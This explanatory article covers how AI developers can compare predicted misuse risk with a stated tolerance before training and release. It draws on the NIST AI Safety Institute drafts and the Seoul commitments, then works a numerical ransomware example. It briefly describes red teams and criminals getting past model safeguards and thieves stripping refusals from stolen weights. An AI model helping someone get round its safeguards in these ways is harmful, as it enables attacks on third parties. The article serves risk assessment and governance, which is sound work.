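# Comparing predicted misuse risk with a stated risk tolerance before training an AI model

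## What is compared, and when

Before training a more capable AI model, a developer can predict how much harm people might do with it and compare that prediction with the most risk the developer has said it will accept. A more capable model usually has new abilities, and some of them would help people who want to cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Depending on the result of the comparison, the developer can train the model, add protections first, delay, or give up the plan.

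The comparison got its name from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The institute was then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. "Dual-use foundation models" was the government's term for large general-purpose models that people could use for seriously dangerous purposes. Six months later, the institute published a second draft under the same title (2025) that removed much of the comparison. Both drafts offer voluntary advice.

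### The terms

Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from people who deliberately use a model to cause it. For example, if criminals could use a model to help them shut down hospital computers, the misuse risk would include both the chance that they do so within, say, a year and the severity of the harm to patients. Unintended harm, such as when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, does not count as misuse risk.

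Much of the misuse risk depends on factors outside the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out that these include what malicious people want, what resources they have, and how well society can defend itself. An attack is usually a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Someone with perfect instructions for making a toxin still needs the materials, and controls on those materials may do more to prevent an attack than anything the developer does.

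For this reason the institute recommended working through one threat profile at a time. A threat profile describes a kind of attacker, the steps that lead to the harm, and which of those steps a model could help with. One ability can require several profiles. A criminal gang and a hostile state could both use a model that finds security holes in software by itself, but they would use it differently, so the institute treated them as separate profiles. For chemical and biological weapons, it suggested three kinds of attacker besides states: an organised violent group with some money, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

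Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation has said in advance it will accept. Many writers call it a risk threshold. A developer might state, for example, that it will accept at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. Stating the limit in advance matters because a developer that picks its limit after seeing the results can pick one that the results satisfy.

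Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. A model that repeats a textbook page about a poison adds almost nothing, since people can already read the textbook. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a new model gives hackers a lot of help, and a rival's model already on sale gives them the same help. The new model adds a great deal of risk compared with textbooks and search engines, but almost none compared with the rival's model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute put both rival models and other tools into its baseline, which was to include "existing models or other digital tools". On that reading, a developer can find its own model acceptable because a competitor has already released something as dangerous.

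Because risk is hard to measure, developers often use stand-ins for it. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make extra protections necessary, such as guiding someone with a basic biology degree through the production of a known pathogen. Most companies' published policies rely on these thresholds. A compute threshold is a cruder stand-in that sets an amount of training computation above which a model gets closer scrutiny. For example, a rule might require a full risk assessment for any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The great advantage of a compute threshold is that the developer knows the amount of computation before training starts. But that amount is only a rough guide to which dangerous abilities a model will have, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that its relationship to any given risk is uncertain.

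### Starting, continuing, releasing

A developer can make the comparison at several moments, and it knows different things at each of them.

Before training starts there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast the planned model's risk from proxy models, which are similar models that have already been studied. If the forecast is too low, the developer ends up with a model more dangerous than it has prepared for, and if it is too high, the developer delays or gives up a harmless model and any good it would have done. The institute advised developers with uncertain forecasts to rely on them less by measuring the model's abilities at intervals throughout development.

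Once training is under way, the developer can test partly trained versions of the model. The tests replace some guesswork with evidence, though a dangerous ability may appear between one test and the next. Stopping is also commercially difficult, because a company that has spent most of the budget for a training run has a strong reason to finish it. In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended revisiting the risk estimates before each decision that might significantly increase the abilities of concern.

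At release, the model is finished and the developer can test it thoroughly, including by hiring a "red team" to try to get past its safeguards. These measures against misuse include refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. Release changes how many people can reach the model, and how much control the developer keeps depends on the form of release. If users reach the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. If users can also train the model further on their own data, they may be able to weaken its refusals. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer has little chance of taking them back.

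The usual failure at release is that the tests miss something. A determined attacker may have more time than the testers had, or may learn a technique published months later. To allow for this, the institute suggested leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the tolerance, and making it wider where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain.

A training gate is a decision point where training may not start or continue unless stated conditions are met. A release gate is the same kind of decision point for making a finished model available.

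Checking a model's risk only before release is not enough, because outsiders can steal an unreleased model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot stop this by suspending an account. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommended that testers work out what an attacker could achieve with access to the weights.

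Employees might also help an outside thief or misuse the model themselves, and companies often have in-house versions with fewer safeguards than the public one. The institute's suggestions included logging what employees do with a model, limiting who can access it, and requiring several employees to be present when anyone uses it. These measures work only if they are in place by the time the weights exist. A developer that waits until release to consider these risks has already been exposed to theft during training and testing.

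### Earlier advice and the Seoul pledge

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before it wrote any guidance specific to misuse. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. In it, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk sufficiently. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The advice addresses dangers that someone has already recognised, so a developer still planning a model would first need a way to forecast them.

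The companies themselves then made a promise. On 21 May 2024, during an international AI summit in Seoul, the British government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it had announced jointly with South Korea. The copy in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 organisations that agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. More had joined by February 2025.

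Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company would avoid crossing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, particularly praised the commitment to halt.

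That sentence covers both training and release, and it goes further than most of what governments had asked for. But the commitments are voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the thresholds were those at which each company deemed a risk intolerable, so two companies could face the same risk, set different thresholds, and both keep their word. The companies did agree to involve governments in defining the thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for building and deploying the most advanced models.

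### The first NIST draft

The institute's first draft, dated July 2024, supplied the procedure that the Seoul pledge lacked. The institute wrote it under an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The draft has seven objectives, each with several recommended practices, and four of them cover the comparison.

A developer's first step (Objective 1) was to list the threat profiles, assess how much harm each could lead to, and estimate the planned model's dangerous abilities from those of existing models. Under Practice 2.1 it was then to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", with a separate threshold for each threat profile. Under Practice 3.2 it was to compare "predicted misuse risk to the organization's risk tolerance" before developing any model with increased "capabilities of concern". The tolerance applied again at release,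 when the developer was to widen access to a model only if the misuse risk was within that tolerance (Objective 5).

Practice 3.2 falls under Objective 3, which concerns model theft, and its recommendations cover only theft, although its heading is broader. The practice advised the developer to combine the model's estimated abilities with the probability that someone would steal it. If the result was too high, the developer was to "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft was adequately managed and within its thresholds. After improving its security, the developer was to reassess the risk of theft before going ahead.

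Outsiders could misuse an unreleased model mainly by stealing it, so the training gate has to control the risk of theft. A developer with excellent security could therefore train a very dangerous model and still satisfy Practice 3.2, provided it then withheld the model at the release gate. A company with poor security might have to stop at a much less dangerous model. If a company intends to publish its weights, theft hardly matters because everyone will have the model anyway, so nearly all the protection has to come from the decision about release.

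The institute gave broader advice in an appendix of example safeguards. If the other practical safeguards could not protect a model from misuse, including theft and abuse by insiders, it might be appropriate to substantially change the development plan "or else not develop the model at all".

The tolerance was less firm than the word "unacceptable" suggests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks when setting thresholds, and to keep refining those thresholds, for example when the expected benefits increased. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since people accept risks from medicines that they would not accept from sweets. But the company that estimates the benefits also earns money from them, and it may raise its limit just as a promising model approaches it.

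### What the second draft changed

The institute took comments on the first draft in August and September 2024 and published the second on 15 January 2025. NIST said that the revision drew on feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The changes that bear on the comparison are these:

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
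| Limit on risk | Name an unacceptable level of misuse risk, with a threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations, and consider the risk in the context of the organisation's tolerances |
| Before training | Compare predicted misuse risk with the tolerance; adjust or halt until the risk of theft is within thresholds | No separate comparison; adjust or halt on learning of an increased risk of unauthorised access, until it is adequately managed |
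| Release | Release only within the tolerance; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | Decide on the basis of the available safeguards and how well they work; otherwise modify or delay |
| If safeguards are not enough | Change the plan, or do not develop the model at all | Change the plan, including by delaying development if necessary |
| Margin of safety | Gap between estimated risk and the tolerance | Gap between estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world |

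The important change is in the halt clause. In the first draft, a forecast that the next model would be much more dangerous could by itself be a reason to stop. In the second, the trigger is new information about security. The new clause therefore does not clearly apply to a company whose defences have not changed in a year but whose next model will be far more useful to terrorists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept a more general recommendation next to the clause, which says that a developer should sufficiently reduce the risk of unauthorised access before building a model whose safety depends on secrecy. That recommendation could still stop such a company, but "sufficiently" no longer refers to any limit that the company has written down.

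In the second draft, risk tolerance remained one of several considerations in choosing mitigations, and the institute still suggested that developers document why the risks of a release were within their tolerances. But the draft dropped the separate practice of deciding what risk is unacceptable, so a developer could follow most of it without ever stating a limit.

A developer that followed the second draft would have a better forecast of misuse risk than under the first, but less to compare it with. The second draft has fuller advice on choosing proxy models, asks for threat profiles before training, and recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of each. It also suggests checking old predictions against the real-world effects of proxy models.

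The revision has some merit. The institute acknowledged in both drafts that nobody could yet measure these risks well, and a company can match protections to abilities without claiming to know the probability of an attack. However, the revision leaves the company to judge at the time what protection is "adequate".

It is hard to say who persuaded the institute. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had instead responded to the first draft by asking for objectives that followed the order of a model's life, beginning with an assessment before training. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to the second draft with *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), which put risk thresholds first among five requested changes.

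### What became of the guidance

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines. The last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's regulation database entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, is the end of the second consultation on 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order under which NIST began the work; he did so five days after the second draft came out. NIST has since published other guidance in the same series, including NIST AI 800-4, a review of current practices and challenges.

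The institute has changed its name twice. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2026, NIST (2026) described the centre's focus areas as spreading the use of AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, following the competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last could include model theft, but misuse by a model's own users is not listed by name.

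The US centre for AI safety is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This worried critics who want the centre's findings to be independent, but others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

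The centre still has a role in the government's arrangements for testing the most advanced models before deployment, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) noted in October. The White House completed a voluntary framework for that testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tests before deployment can inform the decision whether to release a model, but they come too late to prevent its theft during training.

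## How the comparison works, with an example in numbers

Companies in other dangerous industries routinely make this kind of comparison. If the estimated risk is above the limit, they usually add safety measures and estimate the risk again (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed the steps for AI developers but gave no arithmetic. Two later papers supply some. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) calculated how much harm an AI assistant would add by helping amateurs, and compared this with a threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a longer method that also estimates how many more attacks a model would lead to. A simple calculation that draws on both can show how a developer could decide.

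Suppose a developer is planning a model that will be better than today's models at breaking into computers. The developer worries about ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Every number in this example is invented.

The developer first sets its tolerance at no more than $10 million a year of expected harm from these attacks. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $100 million in damage counts the same as a guaranteed loss of $10 million. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer this form of tolerance, stated as probability times severity over a period of time. If nobody can put a number on the severity, they suggest describing the harm in words and limiting its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical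 infrastructure.

### From proxy models to a chain of steps

The developer starts with proxy models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised choosing ones that many people use and researchers have studied, because there is evidence of how they have actually been misused and how well safeguards have worked. Less similar models can also be useful. If a much weaker model already helps criminals, the developer should prioritize that risk when testing the new one.

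It then writes its threat profiles. There are far more possible attacks than anyone can study. Murray and colleagues counted 560 kinds of cyberattack by combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) settled on nine. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to benefit from AI. This approach can miss an attack that nobody has tried before.

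Next, the developer breaks each attack into steps and estimates the chance of success at each one, assuming the earlier steps have worked. In the invented example there are four:

- The gang gets into the company's network (40%).
- It spreads to the important computers (50%).
- It avoids detection while it does so (50%).
- It locks the files so that the company cannot restore them (50%).

The gang has to succeed at every step, so the developer multiplies the four figures and gets a 5% chance of a successful attack. The developer expects, based on the proxy models, that the new model will help only with the first step, raising the chance of getting in from 40% to 56%. The chance of a successful attack would then rise to 7%.

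The breakdown also shows that even if the model got the gangs into every network they tried, only 12.5% of attacks would succeed, because the gangs would often fail at the other steps. It also lets an expert who thinks the 7% is wrong say which of the four figures to change.

### Attempts, success and damage

A model can lead to more attacks as well as better ones. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes, because a model might attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster. In the example, ten gangs now make two attempts each per year, for a total of 20. The developer expects the model to attract two more gangs, which would raise the total to 24.

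The formula for the added yearly harm, H, is:

H = (attempts × success rate with the model − attempts × success rate without it) × average damage

If a successful attack does $50 million of damage on average, then:

H = (24 × 7% − 20 × 5%) × $50 million = (1.68 − 1.00) × $50 million = $34 million

Total damage would be $84 million a year, but gangs would cause $50 million of that anyway with the tools they already have, so the developer subtracts it. The example assumes that no rival's model gives gangs similar help.

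Clymer and colleagues use a similar subtraction, but they keep the number of attempts fixed. In their version, an amateur's chance of success depends on how long he works at the attack, and the assistant matters because it saves him time. This approach suits a long project such as making a pathogen. For ransomware, where a model might bring in new gangs, a fixed number of attempts would make H too low. With 20 attempts instead of 24, H would be $20 million.

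A developer can estimate the baseline from police records, security companies' reports and past cases. These sources are incomplete because criminals rarely disclose failed attempts and victims often keep quiet. The developer has to ask experts for the figures with the model, because the model does not exist yet. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. A computer then picks a value at random from each range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. This gives a spread of possible harms, from which a developer might conclude, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than $80 million in damage. Experts' ranges for real attacks can be very wide, but the example uses single figures to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

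### Safeguards and theft

H is the harm the model would add if every criminal could use it freely. After release, safeguards prevent some of that harm, unless someone steals the weights and removes them. If safeguards remove a share s of H, and p is the chance in a year that someone steals the weights, then:

Risk after release = H × [(1 − p)(1 − s) + p]

The first part covers the case in which nobody steals the weights and some criminals get past the safeguards. The second covers theft, after which the whole of H is possible. Before release, outsiders can get the model only by stealing it, so:

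Risk while the model is unreleased = H × p

The formula can overstate the risk because it counts every gang as having the model once anyone steals it, but a government that stole it might keep it to itself. The formula can also understate the risk because it leaves out the developer's own employees, who could misuse the model without stealing it.

To estimate s, the developer can pay a red team to get past the safeguards and record how long it takes. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting the testers keep their accounts after doing things that would normally get them banned, and adding to their recorded time the hours a criminal would need to open a new account, as measured by a second team.

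The developer then has to estimate how much harm is prevented by the hours that safeguards add to an attack. Suppose an amateur could carry out an attack with ten weeks of work and is willing to spend twelve. If he needs another four weeks to get past the safeguards, he will probably give up, but someone willing to spend fifteen weeks will carry on. So the developer also needs an estimate of how much time criminals are willing to spend, which the red team cannot supply.

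### The margin of safety

These figures are too unreliable for the developer to plan right up to the limit, so it leaves a margin of safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested leaving one but didn't say how big it should be.

In the example, the developer doubles every estimate before comparing it with the tolerance, which is the same as cutting the tolerance to $5 million. Doubling is easy to check, but it doesn't adjust for how uncertain each estimate is. A developer with a full spread of results could instead require 95% of them to fall below $10 million, so the margin would widen when the experts were less sure.

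The developer could also choose a cautious value for each input, but the overestimates multiply. If it overstates attempts, success and damage by 50% each, its estimate of total damage with the model will be more than three times the true figure. Clymer and colleagues rely on cautious assumptions throughout, but they warn that a developer that takes this too far may be "crying wolf".

### The decision at each gate

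The developer can now compare the predicted risk with its stated tolerance. When it plans the training run, it estimates the chance of theft at 5% a year. When the model is finished, the safeguards remove 80% of the added harm. The model fails the release gate, so the developer improves both the safeguards and its security and tries again.

| Decision | Share of harm safeguards remove (s) | Yearly chance of theft (p) | Estimated risk per year | Doubled for the margin | Result against $10m |
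|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | Not counted | 5% | $1.7m | $3.4m | Pass |
| Release, first attempt | 80% | 5% | $8.2m | $16.3m | Fail |
| Release, second attempt | 90% | 2% | $4.0m | $8.0m | Pass |

On the first attempt at release, the estimate of $8.2 million is below the tolerance, and the model fails only because of the margin. A company eager to launch might well decide then that doubling was excessive, which is a good reason to set the margin in advance, along with the tolerance.

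A developer that passes a gate can proceed. If it fails, it can strengthen its protections, delay, restrict the release or stop, and it can use the formula to help it choose.

Better security alone would not have brought the first attempt within the risk tolerance. Even if theft were impossible, the risk with 80% safeguards would be $6.8 million, or $13.6 million after doubling. Raising the safeguards to 90% would have been just enough, since the doubled risk would be $9.9 million with the chance of theft still at 5%. At the training gate, only security affects the risk. If the chance of theft were 15%, the doubled risk would be $10.2 million, and the developer would have to improve its security before it started training.

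**Delaying** gives the developer time to build better safeguards or get a more reliable estimate. But if the model already exists, someone can still steal it during the delay, so the $1.7 million a year remains.

The developer might restrict release by offering the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, or by turning off the features that criminals would find most useful. It would then re-estimate s for this smaller group of users. If it published the weights instead, the risk would be the full $34 million before any margin.

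Stopping before training means giving up the plan to train the model. Stopping after training means never releasing the model, and also deleting its weights to remove the risk of theft. If a developer cannot achieve the protections its risk tolerance requires, Campos and colleagues would pause development until it can.

A developer can work out what those protections are before training the model. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the model's abilities and the strength of the protections determine the third. In the example, with a tolerance of $10 million, an H of $34 million and a 2% chance of theft, safeguards must remove at least 87% of the harm. The developer can then ask its engineers whether they can achieve this. If they cannot, it may be about to spend a large sum on a model that it will not be able to release, even though the plan easily passes the training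 gate.

### Records and repetition

Each step should leave a record that someone else can check. The table below combines the main suggestions in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's two drafts.

| Step | What to record | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast abilities from proxy models | The proxy models, and how the new model is likely to differ | During training, more often if the forecast is uncertain |
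| Write threat profiles | The list, and why it covers enough | When research reveals a new kind of misuse |
| Estimate harm and subtract the baseline | A risk assessment for each profile, and a check of old predictions against events | When there is new evidence of real harm, or society becomes easier or harder to attack |
| Estimate the risk of theft | Evidence on security, including the results of trial break-ins | From time to time, and before any decision that may greatly increase dangerous abilities |
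| Test the safeguards | The safeguards, the red team's methods and its results | After adding safeguards |
| Compare and decide | The tolerance, and why the risk is within it | Before each new form of release |

Checking old predictions is particularly valuable because it can show a developer that its method is wrong. Murray and colleagues make this a main argument for using numbers. If a developer predicts that damage will grow tenfold and it stays flat, something is plainly wrong with the estimate, whereas a developer that predicts "significant" growth can defend the prediction whatever happens.

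Campos and colleagues propose that developers set the tolerance, study the threats and predict the necessary protections before the final training run. The main tasks left would be measuring the finished model and having a red team look for dangers that nobody had predicted.

### How easily the answer changes

The second attempt at release passed with $2 million to spare, but a small error in the forecast would reverse that result. The developer forecast that gangs would get into 56% of the networks they attacked. If the true figure is 62%, the doubled risk is just over $10 million, which exceeds the tolerance.

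A bigger error in the forecast can put the risk over the tolerance. Suppose the model gets gangs into 96% of networks, so that 12% of attacks succeed instead of 7%. H is then $94 million. With the better safeguards and security, the risk after release is $11.1 million, which is over the tolerance even before adding a margin. If the model is less useful than expected and 6% of attacks succeed, that risk is $2.6 million. Most developers would struggle to tell before training which of these models they would get.

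The more dangerous model would pass the training gate, because its doubled risk before release is $9.4 million, assuming 12% success and a 5% chance of theft. To release it afterwards with a 2% chance of theft, the developer would need safeguards that removed about 97% of the added harm.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose a rival's model is already on sale, and gangs using it make 24 attempts a year and succeed in 6.5% of them. Against that baseline, the new model adds only $6 million a year. With the original 80% safeguards and 5% chance of theft, the doubled risk is $2.9 million, so the model that failed the release gate now passes comfortably.

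Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk estimates to inform these decisions, but not as the sole basis of a strict rule, because the estimates are so unreliable.

### What the formula leaves out

Average damage of $50 million per successful attack could mean that every such attack costs about that much, or that one in a thousand costs $50 billion and the rest cost nothing. H is the same in both cases, but a government would care a great deal about the difference. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately. A developer could also set a second limit, on the probability that harm exceeds some very large amount.

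The formula also doesn't account for attacks that share a cause. If one flaw in widely used software lets the gangs into every company that runs it, dozens of attacks may succeed in the same week. The yearly average might not change, but hospitals and repair firms that could cope with one attack a month might not cope with thirty at once. Estimates can also share a cause of error. If the developer's tests fail to reveal what a model can do, the risk estimates in every threat profile based on those tests will be too low, and studying more profiles will not correct this.

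Staying within the tolerance for each threat profile also doesn't limit the total risk. The developer in the example could release a model with nine profiles, each at $4.0 million a year, and add $36 million a year of expected harm without exceeding its tolerance for any of them. Murray and colleagues would like a single figure for total risk, but to make credible estimates they had to describe each attack so narrowly that their scenarios left out much of the risk.

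The risk from theft also adds up over time, because a thief can still use the weights in later years, but the formula counts only the chance of theft in a single year. If the developer in the example kept its model unreleased for four years with a 5% chance of theft each year, the chance that someone had stolen it by the end would be 19%. The doubled risk for the fourth year would be $12.6 million, which is over the limit, unless better tools had made the stolen model obsolete by then.

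The model may also help defenders. Security teams could use it to find and repair the flaws that gangs exploit. If only 4% of attacks succeeded as a result, there would be slightly fewer successful attacks than before the model existed, and H would be −$2 million. Murray and colleagues left such defences out of their cyber study because they expected that attackers were likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true at first, but a developer that never counts defensive benefits will sometimes hold back a model that would have made people safer.

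Finally, s is likely to fall once a model is public, because far more people will look for ways around its safeguards than any red team could employ, and one of them may publish a method that works for almost any request. In the example, the model no longer passes if its safeguards remove less than 87% of the harm, and below about 72% the risk exceeds $10 million even without any doubling.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team continue its work after release, including on the black markets where criminals buy such methods. If the team's results suggest that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month limit by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because amateurs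 needed time to use their new access. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days to prepare.

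## The case for a numerical limit on risk

The developer in the invented example set its tolerance at $10 million a year of expected harm. Real AI developers rarely name such a figure. Most set limits on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and do not say how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argue that developers should state this.

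### What a number adds

The main argument for a numerical limit on risk is that it applies directly to the harm people want to avoid. A model's abilities are only a rough guide to harm, and a company that sets limits on abilities can choose the wrong ones. It might hold back a model that knows a lot of virology, even though the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work. It might also release a model that writes convincing scam emails in fifty languages.

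A number also lets a developer compare different dangers. Suppose a company sets two limits in words: no model may match an expert hacker, and no model may guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen. Nobody can tell from the wording whether those limits allow the same amount of harm. If the company states both in expected deaths per year, it may find that it accepts a hundred times as much risk from one as from the other, and move some of its safety spending to the larger one. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could do this by estimating the risks, without setting a limit.

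An estimate on its own does not oblige anyone to act. A team can report a one-in-1,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack, and managers can still release the model. If the company has already set a limit of one in 100,000, the managers have to add protections, stop, or openly break the company's rule. The limit has this effect only if the company sets it before spending a billion dollars on the model.

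A limit on risk also leaves the developer free to choose its protections. A rule requiring a particular kind of filter might be out of date within a year, whereas a company under a risk limit can use whatever works, and gains from inventing something cheaper. The disadvantage is that compliance is harder to check. An inspector can easily see whether a company has installed a filter, but checking a risk estimate means going through the reasoning behind it, and may require making a second estimate.

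Companies that name no figure still accept some level of risk. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points out that a company that calls its protections sufficient has implicitly made a judgement about probability and severity. Because the judgement is implicit, outsiders can't tell if it changes. For example, a company that promises to avoid "severe" harm can accept more risk every year without changing the wording of its policy.

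### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public "unacceptable" if it is above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million.

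When a risk falls between two limits like these, the operator must usually make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This rule requires the operator to keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer in the earlier example passed the release gate with an estimated risk of $4.0 million a year. With a single limit, it would not have to reduce the risk further, but under the nuclear rule it would have to spend another $200,000 on monitoring if that would prevent $1 million of harm. Critics complain that the rule is vague and encourages too much caution.

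The limits are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. A common limit for an individual's risk of death is one in a million per year, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. With limits this varied, an AI developer could find an established one to suit almost any model.

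These industries do have a way to check whether they are within their limits. Aviation engineers measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring down the aircraft. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers calculate the risk instead of waiting for crashes because a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to complete a billion hours. Accidents and near misses then show them where their calculations were wrong.

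AI developers lack most of the evidence that older industries use to estimate risk. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and misuse begins with a person's decision to attack someone. There are few records of past incidents, so developers rely mainly on modelling and expert opinion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older industries also became safer by learning from accidents, but an AI-designed pandemic would do too much harm for that approach to be acceptable. Fraud and ransomware, however, happen often enough for developers to compare their predictions with events.

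### Turning the limit into measurements

A developer cannot directly measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on hacking tasks or how much criminals are using AI, measure danger. Key control indicators, such as how often users get past the safeguards, measure protection. The developer pairs the two so that if the danger reaches a certain level, the protection must reach a matching one.

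Campos and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer wants to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. If its model completes 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, the developer must protect the model's weights to the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Any two of the risk limit, the Cybench score and the security level determine the third, so a company that can only manage the second security level must keep its model's score below 60% or admit that it accepts more than a 1% risk. Campos and colleagues expect developers will usually have to adjust the model's abilities, because few protections against the worst harms exist.

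Campos and colleagues suggest finding a figure such as the 60% through a Delphi survey, in which experts make estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A test score would then correspond to a real-world risk. But the result would depend heavily on the experts' judgement, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking abilities to risk in this way is still difficult.

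They also treat the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among different dangers. A company that concentrates on programming might allocate most of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and very little to biological risks. This deals with a weakness in the earlier example, where the developer could release a model with nine threat profiles at $4.0 million each because each was below the $10 million limit. If the nine profiles shared the $10 million equally, each would get about $1.1 million, and the model would fail.

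### Margins and baselines

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For abilities related to weapons, they advise setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. They would also ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, because they considered virtually all safeguards unreliable. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have to count the full $34 million of added harm, and could not use a filter to get its model through the release gate.

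A margin can also come from how the developer reads an uncertain test. Suppose a developer will accept a model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by up to 10 percentage points. A trial finds a rise of 8 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 14. The model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if it uses the top of the range. Raman and colleagues allow either method, but say the developer should run a larger trial when the range overlaps the threshold. They do not want a limit so strict that any detectable effect exceeds it, since that would discourage developers from measuring carefully.

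They accept web searches as a baseline and, for some purposes, other models. But they warn that relying on comparisons with other models puts a developer on a "slippery slope". If ten models come out in turn, each 20% riskier than the one before, the last is about six times as risky as the original baseline, although each increase looked small. The problem is worst for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

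*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to add no risk. This rule prevents risk from rising gradually, as it could if each new model were allowed to add a little.

The increase also needs to be stated in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

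Raman and colleagues supply few numbers themselves. A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, and their examples of more precise thresholds use the placeholders x% and y% instead of figures.

### The value judgements behind the number

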